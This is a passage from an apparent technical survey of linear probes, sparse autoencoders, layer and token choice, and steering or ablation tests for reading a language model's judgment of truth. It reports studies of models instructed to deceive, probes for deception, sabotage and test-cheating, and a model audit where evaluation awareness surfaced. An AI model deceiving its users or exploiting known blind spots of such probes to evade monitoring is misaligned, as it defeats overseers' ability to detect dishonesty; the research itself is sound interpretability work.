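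The gap between 6% and 35% probably overstates the SAE's disadvantage, partly because the SAE covers layer 6, while the best layer for a probe is 11. A probe halfway through GPT-2 has an AUROC of about 0.70, which corresponds to only about 13% of the variance if the classes are equally large and their scores are normally distributed with the same spread. The comparison also sets one feature against a weighted sum of all the entries of an activation. It is good evidence that no single feature at layer 6 encodes correctness, but a combination of features might do much better.

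Making an SAE larger or sparser doesn't seem to help. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the number of features made little difference and that SAEs with more active features per token gave better probes. Tyagi and Heimersheim likewise got worse results on spam emails with an SAE that had 262,000 features, about 259 of them active at a time, than with one that had 16,384 features, about 408 of them active. There may be a trade-off, since fewer active features are easier for a person to read through but retain less of what a classifier needs.

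### Using features to suggest hypotheses

Someone who works with SAEs could reply that classification is the wrong test, because a list of features can suggest concepts the researcher hasn't thought of, and a probe can't. Kantamneni and colleagues accept part of this, calling their study a single data point about the usefulness of SAEs rather than a verdict on the whole approach.

One of their own cases supports the reply. On a task to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text, a feature with an AUROC of 0.82 was active mainly on punctuation, which led them to discover that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But they could reach the same conclusion without an SAE by running the ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, where its highest scores were also on punctuation.

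Few researchers inspect their probes like this, but they should, because it takes little work. An SAE still has the advantage of breaking a probe into several parts, each with its own examples. Templeton and colleagues also found features more useful than simple directions when they had only a handful of examples. They computed each direction by subtracting the activations for negative examples from those for positive ones, using the same examples that had led them to a feature. They could not interpret any of the directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended, even where the feature succeeded.

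The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit is probably the best case for the reply, although the hypothesis came not only from the SAE but also from the model's explicit remarks about being tested, which had become more frequent during training. Once the researchers had the hypothesis, contrast vectors from single pairs of prompts were enough to test it.

Failing to find a feature may be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. The SAE may have no feature for it, may have split it into many, or may have one with a misleading label. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed during training, and it says that this doesn't rule out deception. If a search does find a feature, that feature is a candidate readout. Like a fitted direction, it still has to do well on examples where the model's judgment differs from the truth, from the model's reply and from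 the familiarity of the text.

### Neurons as an alternative

SAEs became popular because researchers thought individual neurons were too hard to interpret. A neuron is one entry of the vector inside a feed-forward step, and the standard view is that each responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. But SAE features don't always improve on neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which SAE features were worse than neurons at disentangling geographic data in GPT-2 Small.

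Neurons also have practical advantages because they are part of the model: there is no reconstruction error, no sparsity penalty to choose, and no risk that a separately trained dictionary has left the concept out. But a researcher still has to rank the neurons by some contrast or trust their descriptions, and a neuron with one clear function may detect negation or famous names instead of the model's judgment. Even if every neuron had one clear function, a judgment about whether Sydney is the capital of Australia could still be spread over hundreds of them, and a fitted direction would then be the more natural way to read it.

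## Choosing the layer and the token

Each direction and feature discussed so far comes from a single layer and token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence gives 320 activations to choose from. Choosing the one that best separates the labels is not enough, because probes at two layers can classify the same examples equally well by detecting different variables. And if the probe is at the wrong token, the model may not yet have read what it is supposed to judge.

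### What is readable at which depth

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) fitted linear probes to pairs of true and false statements, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The false answer is always a true answer about someone else, so the words alone reveal little about which statement is true. In seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes at the first layer had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.60. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model, for example layer 19 of 28. The AUROC fell between the best layer and the last, by 0.018 in the largest model and by about 0.085 in the two smallest.

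The best layer can be much earlier if single words are enough to predict the label. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for biased text in two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. The best layer was the first or second in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias. So if a "truth" probe works best at layer 2, it is probably detecting vocabulary. On an easier version of the data, the probes were nearly perfect at every layer, so comparing layers didn't help in choosing one.

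Late layers have a different problem. At the end of a prompt, the activation at the final layer directly determines the probabilities of the next token. In the Sydney case a probe there may detect the coming "yes" even if the model judges the claim to be false. (Jayabahu's ally-only probes, which ranked the true bit backwards for rivals, came from this layer.)

A distinction can also be present in middle layers and missing from the output. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) studied guard models, which label transcripts of AI agents as safe or unsafe. It used pairs of transcripts with identical messages and actions, but in one transcript, the description of the tool the agent called lacked some information. The outputs of three guard models ranked the unsafe transcript higher no more often than chance, while a difference in means at a middle layer ranked up to 94% of the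 pairs correctly. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, this readout was near chance. The guards' activations therefore encoded that the tool in use was poorly described, which falls short of a judgment that using it was unsafe.

### A truth probe that reverses with depth

Poulis and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that different layers can hold different variables. For each of nine tasks, they fitted a logistic regression at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using the activation at the final full stop.

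| Task | Example | Where the probe becomes accurate |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany. | Late |
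| Double counting, six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece. | Late |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late, with a weaker separation |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late, with a weaker separation |

The probe trained on affirmative single facts was nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, it had an AUROC of about 0 at layers 4 to 10, so it ranked almost every false statement above every true one. Probes trained on the same affirmative statements at the middle layers also worked on negated ones.

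To explain the reversal, Poulis and colleagues used two vectors from Bürger and colleagues. The first, t_G, points from false to true in all sentences, and the second, t_P, changes sign when a sentence contains "not". At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G for only 0.1. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was falling.

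We would roughly expect this, because a probe fitted to affirmative statements reverses on negated ones when t_P is longer than t_G. If the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, their shares of variance are proportional to their squared lengths, so the probe should reverse at layer 7, be near chance at layer 12 and transfer at layer 16. At layer 7, more training data of the same kind would only make the probe better at detecting that "Paris" and "France" belong together, and wouldn't fix the reversal.

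Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12 in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition within the model rather than a universal property of truth directions. So when a probe transfers to negated statements in one model but not in another, the difference may come from the choice of layer as much as from the model.

No single layer suits every question. At layer 12, for example, the probe for one-operation sums still had an AUROC of only about 0.65. The model has to compute 37 + 15 before it can compare the answer with the stated result, so an early layer may not yet encode a judgment.

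On the counting tasks, the probe was nearly perfect with two cities, which the model can check separately. With three or more, the AUROC dropped to about 0.8 even at the best layers. A probe trained on two cities scored 0.57 on five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five. But Poulis and colleagues labeled the statements by their true answers and didn't examine the model's own answers, so part of the drop may come from the model miscounting.

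They then repeated the experiment but asked for a verdict, putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple factual tasks, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones, whereas different wordings of the request gave similar directions. Transfer from arithmetic to facts improved. At layer 25, the average AUROC on the first three factual tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for the probe for one-operation sums, and from a weak score to 0.96 for the probe for two operations. Transfer to the harder counting tasks remained poor. In the two Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in transfer from counting to simple facts.

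In control tests, replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, while dropping the word "Answer" brought the direction close to that of the bare statement again. Replacing the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." also changed the direction, but less, and didn't improve transfer in the same way. The full effect therefore seems to require both a request for a verdict and a cue to give it.

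A request like this makes the model more likely to form a verdict at all. It also means the verdict agrees with the "yes" or "no" the model is about to give on nearly every example, so the better transfer may come partly from detecting that answer.

### Rules for picking a layer

The usual rule is to fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that scores best on validation data. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, did this to detect harmful responses in three models with about 8 billion parameters each. They chose layers 20, 14 and 34, so a layer number can't simply be copied from one model to another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. On the single-fact task of Poulis and colleagues, that rule could easily select a layer between 4 and 10, where the probe reverses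 on negated statements. Validating on examples of the same kind as the training examples can't detect this reversal.

Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues chose the layer before fitting a probe. They compared how far apart the classes are with how widely each class scatters:

R = (‖μ₁ − μ‖² + ‖μ₀ − μ‖²) / (V₁ + V₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of true and false statements, μ is the overall mean, V₁ and V₀ are the variances within the two classes, and everything is averaged over the entries of the activation. R is high where truth accounts for much of the variation, which isn't necessarily where truth is easiest to read. In Llama-3.1-8B at layer 25, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance on single facts but only 1% on one-operation sums, although a probe separated true from false statements on both. Poulis and colleagues also found that R peaked at different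 layers for different tasks.

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one statement, copies in a single activation from a run on another statement, and checks whether the output moves towards that of the other run. Repeating this for each layer and token shows which activations affect the output, so the choice is at least based on activations that the model uses. But patching a late layer at the last token of the prompt nearly always changes the output, because the model computes the next word almost directly from that activation. A strong effect there is therefore not evidence that the activation encodes a judgment.

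We can detect a layer that encodes the coming word by changing the answer format. We can fit one direction with "Yes" and "No" as the possible answers and another with "True" and "False", and prefer a layer where the two directions agree and each works on the other's data. Agreement between formats can't rule out a variable that affects both in the same way, such as a wish to please the user. Lu applied a similar check to the labels, swapping which of two letters meant "correct" and comparing the model's confident verdicts under the two mappings. Lu also examined single layers and found that, after controlling for the answer's probability and length, wrong answers that the model endorsed scored above correct ones that it rejected in 464 of 560 estimates, about 83%. About half of the confidence intervals lay entirely above zero. The result therefore doesn't depend on one layer, although it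 is weak at many of them.

When we know which variable we want to exclude, the most useful rule is probably to choose the layer whose probe transfers best to a second task. Even a small set of negated statements would have ruled out layers 4 to 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B by how well probes transferred between five kinds of truth, including definitions, fiction and ethics. Their probes still failed on lies that please the user, because none of the five kinds separates truth from flattery. Once we have used a task to choose the layer, it is no longer an independent test.

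Published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often cover only a few layers, so someone using them may have little choice of layer. In that case, fitting a plain probe at both the SAE's layer and the best layer is worthwhile. If the probe at the SAE's layer is much worse, the layer may be why the SAE has no good feature.

### The best of many scores is too high

Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.80 at each of 32 layers, and we test it on 100 true and 100 false statements. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error σ of about 0.031. The highest of the 32 will exceed 0.80 by about

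2.07 σ √(1 − ρ)

on average, where ρ is the correlation between the errors at different layers and 2.07 is the expected maximum of 32 independent standard normal variables. If the errors were independent, we would report 0.865. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are strongly correlated. With ρ = 0.9 the excess is about 0.02, and it grows if we also search over tokens and fitting methods.

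*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this bias in models of brain recordings. In 36 comparisons, choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In nine comparisons, a middle layer beat the output only when it was chosen on test data. In another eleven, a middle layer was still better when chosen on validation data, but the largest advantage also appeared in a copy of the model with random weights, so it came from the model's design rather than its training.

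The remedy is to fit the direction on one set of examples, choose the layer and token on a second, and use a third only once, for the final score. If examples are scarce, nested cross-validation can serve the same purpose. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve each of 444 programming tasks. In each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco set aside a fifth of the tasks, chose the layer by cross-validation on the rest, and scored the chosen probe on the tasks set aside. The average AUROC was 0.881.

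The chosen layer was much less stable than the score. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and each of the other five layers at least twice. Their cross-validated scores differed by at most 0.005, so the choice has little effect on accuracy, but the data don't show that the signal is located at layer 30. Di Cicco also recorded only the last eight of the model's 36 layers, which leaves out most of the range that Wu and Wei found best for truth, roughly layers 23 to 29 in a model of this depth.

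Selection bias can be small. *The Confidence Manifold* compared nested with ordinary cross-validation and found differences of +0.005 for one model and −0.026 for another, where a positive value means the ordinary method was too optimistic. However, the search it describes was over ten numbers of dimensions rather than layers.

Whether the bias matters also depends on the claim. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of whether models register that a question is too vague to answer, reports that probes transfer poorly between some datasets. The study picked the best layer for each held-out dataset, which can only make transfer look better, so it treats those scores as upper bounds. This makes the finding of poor transfer more convincing, but it would weaken a claim of good transfer.

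A realistic layer choice can also change how robust a probe appears. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts in textbook style and tested them on other styles. The average loss in AUROC was 0.095 with a separate layer for each style and 0.080 with one layer chosen using all the styles. The loss was greater when the layer was chosen using textbook wording alone, which is the only option for someone who doesn't know what style to expect.

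### Combining layers

We can fit a probe at each of several layers and average their scores instead of choosing one layer. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, does this with six layers. It drops any layer whose probe has a training loss above 0.6 (always predicting 50% gives 0.69), though all six layers passed. Since this rule uses only training data, it adds no selection bias to the test score.

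Combining layers often improves classification, given enough data. On Qwen3-4B, Jiao and Anderson's single-layer probe averaged 80.7 across six benchmarks (on a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms), and a readout that combined layers averaged 86.2. When they left the tested benchmark out of training, the averages were 62.6 and 65.7, so the gain shrank from 5.5 points to 3.1.

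Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads one layer at the last token with one that reads all layers at all tokens. In the model with 7 billion parameters, the smaller probe has 3,584 weights and the larger one has 100,352. With 32 labeled examples, the larger probe's AUROC was up to 0.28 lower. It overtook the smaller probe at about 10,000 to 30,000 examples, depending on the model. With a million examples, its AUROC was 0.08 higher on the smallest model and less than 0.005 higher on the two largest. Nobody has thousands of examples in which a model verifiably judges one thing and says another, so the smaller probe is the better choice for studying such cases.

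Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, use the changes in the activation from layer to layer instead of the activations themselves. They report better results than conventional probes and less reliance on particular words.

All of these methods make it harder to say what the score measures. A combined probe could draw on word associations at layer 7, the verdict at layer 16 and the upcoming answer at layer 32. Even if the probe classifies very well, we may learn little from it about which of these is the model's judgment.

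### What each token can hold

An activation can only reflect text up to its own token. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia, it answers "Sydney", and we then ask on a new line whether this is correct.

| Token | What it can hold | What it can't hold |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | How well the model knows the subject; the answer it is heading for | A verdict on the answer as written |
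| Token before the answer | The same, and the first word of the answer | A verdict on the answer as written |
| End of the answer or statement | A verdict, mixed with a representation of the last word | The effect of anything that comes later |
| Newline after the answer | A verdict on the completed answer | The effect of the later question |
| Average over a response | Whatever many of its tokens share, such as a consistent stance | The moment at which a verdict formed or changed |

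Di Cicco's probe used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so its AUROC of 0.881 measures how well it predicted success, not how well it judged a finished solution. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every entry of the activation, the probe still reached 0.842. But the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and a probe that detected difficulty from features other than length would also do well.

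For statements, most researchers use the final token because, as Bao and colleagues explain, it can draw on every earlier one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that this doesn't guarantee that the final token encodes the model's verdict, so they prefer to let the method find the relevant token. They also show that ordinary truth probes confidently label words such as "the", "city" and "of" as true or false before the sentence has made any claim, so a probe's score alone doesn't show whether there is a claim to judge.

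The same mismatch arises when researchers fit a direction at the last token and then take its highest score anywhere in the text. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), this did worse than scoring only the last token in all six comparisons, lowering AUROC for truthfulness by up to 0.10. The study didn't try fitting directions to all tokens together, which might have worked better.

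The number of labels also affects how much of the text to use. Wu and Wei compared the last token, a plain average over the last 64 tokens, and an average with learned weights. With 100 labels, the last token was best. With 10,000 labels, the average with learned weights had an error (1 − AUROC) 0.025 to 0.046 lower than the last token.

Averaging activations over the whole response suits longer replies, where nobody knows in advance which word matters. Ying and colleagues did this because it worked best in their tests. But if a long answer first agrees with the user that Sydney is Australia's capital and later names Canberra, the average could be close to neutral and hide both stances.

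It is better to describe the chosen token by its role than by counting back from the end of the prompt. Jayabahu points out that the text introducing the assistant's turn is several tokens long in Llama and shorter in Gemma, so the third token from the end has a different role in each.

### Confidence stored after the answer

The newline after an answer may be one of the best places to look for the model's judgment of that answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own short answers and asked it to rate its confidence. The request came after the newline, so the activation at the newline can't depend on the request. If the model computed its confidence only when asked, changing that activation should have no specific effect on the rating.

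Kumaran and colleagues computed directions from high- and low-confidence answers and steered the model along them at different tokens. Steering at the newline shifted the stated confidence most at layers 21 to 25, while steering at the final colon, directly before the rating, worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline, at the first token of the answer, or at the colon before the answer. It worked at the last token of the answer, but they set that position aside because it also represents the answer's content.

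The newline's activation might have represented the answer's content as well as the model's confidence. An experiment tested this by replacing the activation with one from a different question. When a high-confidence question received the activation from a low-confidence question, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between questions with similar confidence did not consistently raise or lower it.

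They also traced how confidence information moves between tokens by blocking attention, using a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer at layers 22 to 28 changed the rating in about 20% of trials, and blocking attention from the final colon to the newline at layers 30 to 36 changed it in about 21%. Blocking attention from the final colon directly to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than a control. So the model seems to form its confidence just after answering and retrieve it later. With the original, longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the newline had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the hundred or more tokens in between.

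Linear probes at the newline explained about 75% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 20% at the colon before the answer. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10%. Probes could also decode confidence at the token after the newline, where interventions had no effect, so a good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information at that position.

Confidence in an answer differs from a judgment that it is correct, so Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked the same model whether its answers were correct. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A probe at the newline, at layer 30, predicted these replies with an AUROC of 0.986, although the newline again came before the request for a judgment. The best combination of stated confidence, answer probability and actual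 correctness predicted them with an AUROC of 0.908.

The wrong answers are the most informative cases, because the probe can't tell them apart by detecting correctness. Among them, it separated the answers the model later accepted from those it rejected with an AUROC of 0.892. A classifier given only the words and lengths of the question and answer was close to chance at predicting the model's replies, with an AUROC of 0.564 over all trials. The activation at the newline is therefore a strong candidate for encoding the model's own judgment of a short answer, though the probe might still be detecting how plausible or familiar the answer seems.

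Both the newline and the last answer token hold this information. When the researchers replaced the answer tokens with averages, the model lost almost all of its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, as measured by d′, which is 0 at chance and fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activation at the last answer token at layer 15 recovered all of it, and restoring the newline at layer 30 recovered about 74%.

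Removing the newline's information alone had no effect. At layer 27, removing the last answer token's information left a d′ of 0.82, and removing both tokens' information left 0.31. The two positions therefore seem to hold overlapping copies, so editing the newline could erase one copy without changing the model's verdict.

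## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A probe with a high AUROC shows that we can decode something from the activations. It doesn't show that changing the activations along the probe's direction would change what the model does. Even if it would, the model may not normally rely on that direction.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that a readable representation may have no causal connection to the output, and that combining a readout with steering is a stricter test than using either alone. Even the combined test doesn't show whether the model relies on the direction when it isn't being steered.

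### The interventions and what they can show

Let a be an activation, d a direction of length 1, and b the activation at the same layer and token in another run. The main interventions replace a with a new activation a′ and let the remaining layers run as usual.

| Intervention | Formula | What a change in behaviour supports |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | a′ = a + αd | A push along d can change the behaviour |
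| Directional ablation | a′ = a − (a·d)d | The behaviour normally depends on something along d |
| Patching the whole activation | a′ = b | The behaviour depends on something at this layer and token |
| Patching along d | a′ = a + ((b − a)·d)d | The difference in scores between the two runs affects the behaviour |

Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8), a is (3, 1), with a score of 2.6, and b is (−1, 0.5), with a score of −0.2. Patching along d replaces a's score with b's and keeps everything else from a, which gives (1.32, −1.24). This is gentler than steering with a large α, because the model produced the new score on its own.

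Ablation has a catch that is easy to miss. It sets the score to zero, and zero needn't be neutral. If true statements score around 5 and false ones around 3, ablation gives all of them a score far below that of a typical false statement. The model might then reject everything, which would tell us little about how it uses the difference between 5 and 3. Replacing the score with its average m avoids this:

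a′ = a − (a·d − m)d

Patching can also show that a causally important direction isn't specific to the model's own judgment. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." Capable models answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. They found a small subspace (several directions together) that carries the colour when the question is about Anna's belief, and patched it into runs where the question was about reality. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, this moved the readout 87% to 95% of the way to the patched value, against a floor of 3%. Patching from reality runs into belief runs gave the same result.

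The subspace therefore seems to encode a colour but not whether it is the colour Anna believes or the real one, and a separate mechanism selects whether the answer comes from her belief or from reality. A researcher who had tested only questions about reality could have concluded that the subspace encodes the model's judgment of the facts, and every causal test on those questions would have supported that conclusion.

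### Removing what a probe detects

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's predictions change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that a probe's performance needn't correlate with how much the information matters for the task. Later work by Canby and colleagues added that the removal has to be complete, leaving none of the targeted information, and selective, removing nothing else.

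It is hard to remove all the information a direction encodes, and if some remains, unchanged behaviour can't show that the model doesn't use it. Jayabahu removed a truth direction from the Gemma-2-9B model that always lied to rivals, and its behaviour didn't change, but a new probe fitted to the ablated activations still recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. Jayabahu then removed more directions, refitting a probe after each removal to find the next one. At layer 32, the AUROC of a new probe was still about 0.60 after two, four or eight removals, slightly above the 0.58 that probes could reach by chance with shuffled labels. At layer 24, it was 0.997 after eight removals.

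Patching the whole activation did flip the model's answers, so the answers depend on something at that position. But this patch also replaces everything else the activation holds, including the user's role and the prescribed answer.

The opposite problem arises when the removal isn't selective and the behaviour changes because other computation was damaged. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined a direction for one type of failure on medical questions. About 88% of the contrast overlapped with computation that the model needed for the task, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Such a drop doesn't show that the model was using a representation of its own failures.

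### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari and colleagues asked which parts of a truth direction affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements on six topics, along with their negations, and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". As a probe, they used Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction t_G, fitted at layer 20 on the last token of the prompt. It separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, despite the instruction to deceive.

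They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to split up the activation. If w is the probe's direction and the activation is roughly Σ fᵢdᵢ, the probe's score is roughly

w·a ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ).

A feature is aligned with the probe if |w·dᵢ| is large, and Tiwari and colleagues ranked all features by this number. They also ranked the features by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. For this they defined the margin

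M = logit("True") − logit("False"),

where a logit is the score that a model gives a word before turning the scores into probabilities. They averaged the absolute gradient |∂M/∂fᵢ| over the statements. It measures how much M changes when the strength of feature i changes by a tiny amount.

The two rankings had little in common. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, 12 were also among the 100 with the largest gradients, compared with the 0.61 expected by chance. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

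Next they removed groups of features by subtracting their contributions fᵢdᵢ from the activation, and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

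The contrast between 27% and 6% somewhat overstates the difference. Averaged over five samples of the data, removing the shared features changed 10.5% of answers and removing the probe-only features changed 5.9%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. The shared features had the larger effect every time, but the gap on new statements is much smaller.

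Another objection is that the shared features were chosen partly for their effect on the output, so it is unsurprising that removing them changes it. A comparison of groups of 16 features partly answers this objection.

| Features removed | Answers that change | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
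| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features with the largest gradients did no better than those most aligned with the probe, so selecting for the gradient can't be the whole explanation. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a feature, while ablation removes the feature completely. Ablating a feature that is hardly active removes almost nothing, even if its gradient is large.

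The first row is the most useful for finding a judgment. Tiwari and colleagues trained a procedure to find the features that contribute most to the probe's score. A feature's contribution depends on both its average strength and its alignment with the probe, measured by cosine. For example, a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 would contribute 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 5 would contribute 1. Ranking these features by alignment alone would put them in the wrong order. Only 3 of the 16 features in the first row were among the 16 most aligned with the probe.

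Removing the whole direction t_G changed 18.1% of the answers. The probe's direction therefore does affect the output, although most answers survived its removal.

### Why the changed answers weren't more honest

Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared features from a model under instructions to deceive, but this did not make it honest. Becoming honest would have required the model to change its answers from "True" to "False" on false statements and from "False" to "True" on true ones. Across 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, which implies that about 74 of the 90 changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

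Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features supply evidence for "True", so removing them pushes the model towards "False" whatever the statement. They take the consistent direction of the changes as evidence that the features control the output. This is fair, but the split of 86 to 4 exaggerates the consistency. The model answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation, so there were few "False" answers to change. If every answer had been equally likely to change, we would expect a split of about 80 to 10. The ablation changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones.

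The shift towards "False" may also come partly from setting the features to zero. An SAE feature's strength is never negative, so removing a feature that favours "True" can only lower the margin. If Tiwari and colleagues had instead set each feature to its average strength, statements with unusually low strengths would have moved towards "True". That test would better show whether the model uses the features to tell statements apart.

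The method also depends on how much of the probe's signal the SAE reconstructs. Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe for cheating on programming tasks in Qwen3-8B, where the SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's margin. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's classifications of the reconstructed activations, but almost none of its classifications of the original ones. If most of the probe's signal is in the reconstruction error, we can't learn from the features what the model does with it.

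### A general push towards "yes"

If steering along a supposed truth direction makes a model agree that Sydney is the capital of Australia, asking the question in reverse shows whether we changed its verdict or only made it more likely to write "yes".

| Question | If steering changes the verdict to "true" | If steering favours the word "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that Sydney is the capital? | More "yes" | More "yes" |
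| Is it false that Sydney is the capital? | Less "yes" | More "yes" |

We can also estimate how much of the effect is due to each. Let Δ₁ be the change in logit("yes") − logit("no") on the original question and Δ₂ the change on the reversed one. If the two effects simply add up and are equally strong on both questions, then

effect on the verdict = ½(Δ₁ − Δ₂),
effect on the word "yes" = ½(Δ₁ + Δ₂).

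If Δ₁ = 3 and Δ₂ = 1, the effect on the verdict is 1 and the effect on the word is 2, so two thirds of the apparent change in verdict would be a preference for "yes".

Each question needs its own baseline without steering, because even an unsteered model can give inconsistent answers to a question and its reverse. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are biased towards answering "no", whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. In English, turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question increased answers equivalent to B by 31% to 203%.

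Jayabahu's steering experiments show that testing only one value of the bit can be badly misleading. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive rivals, a large positive push at layer 24 along either of two fitted directions made it tell them the truth every time the bit was 1 and never when it was 0. A large negative push did the reverse. If the experiments had included only trials where the bit was 1, the positive push would have looked like a perfect method for making the model honest. The letters for 0 and 1 changed on every trial, so the positive push favoured the meaning "1" rather than a particular letter.

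Jayabahu concludes that one can't tell from such a pattern whether it comes from a truth feature that the model uses or from some other bias towards one answer. The model's answer to rivals is perhaps a reason to favour the second explanation. If the push had made the model judge that the bit was 1, and the model had gone on lying to rivals, it should have answered "0". It answered "1" instead, as if the push had acted on the answer directly.

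### Controls for a steering result

A reversed question is one of several controls. The simplest is to steer along random directions of the same length as the one being tested. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) used this control to test a direction meant to stop models from abandoning right answers when a user challenges them. In OLMo-2 7B, the direction had no more effect than a random one. In Qwen3-8B, it reduced the share of abandoned right answers from 4.8% to 3.2% at best. Random directions also changed how often Qwen3-8B abandoned right answers and how often it corrected wrong ones, and the two rates changed together in a fixed ratio of about 0.6.

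One random direction isn't enough, because its effect may be unusually small or large. With n random directions, of which k have at least as large an effect as the fitted one, a simple p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).

We need to compare the direction with at least 19 random ones to reach p = 0.05. A model may be less sensitive to random directions than to those along which its activations normally vary, so a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels, or to an irrelevant variable such as sentence length, is a tougher comparison.

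We can test whether an intervention is too broad by checking whether it changes neutral choices. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), a study of steering for honesty, included questions such as whether to choose blue or red as a favourite colour, and counted any effect on the choice as an error because honesty has no bearing on it. For a direction that supposedly carries a judgment of facts, we could check that steering doesn't change which of two equally good names the model picks for a cat.

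Neutral questions shouldn't be too remote from the real ones, because a control that uses only unrelated questions could miss a bias that affects the real ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models notice when researchers add a concept's direction to their activations. To check whether this made "yes" more likely in general, the study added the same directions while asking Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". It didn't say "yes" more often. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found much the same for factual questions with a Qwen and a Llama model, but "yes" became far more common on absurd questions that were closer to the one about injected thoughts.

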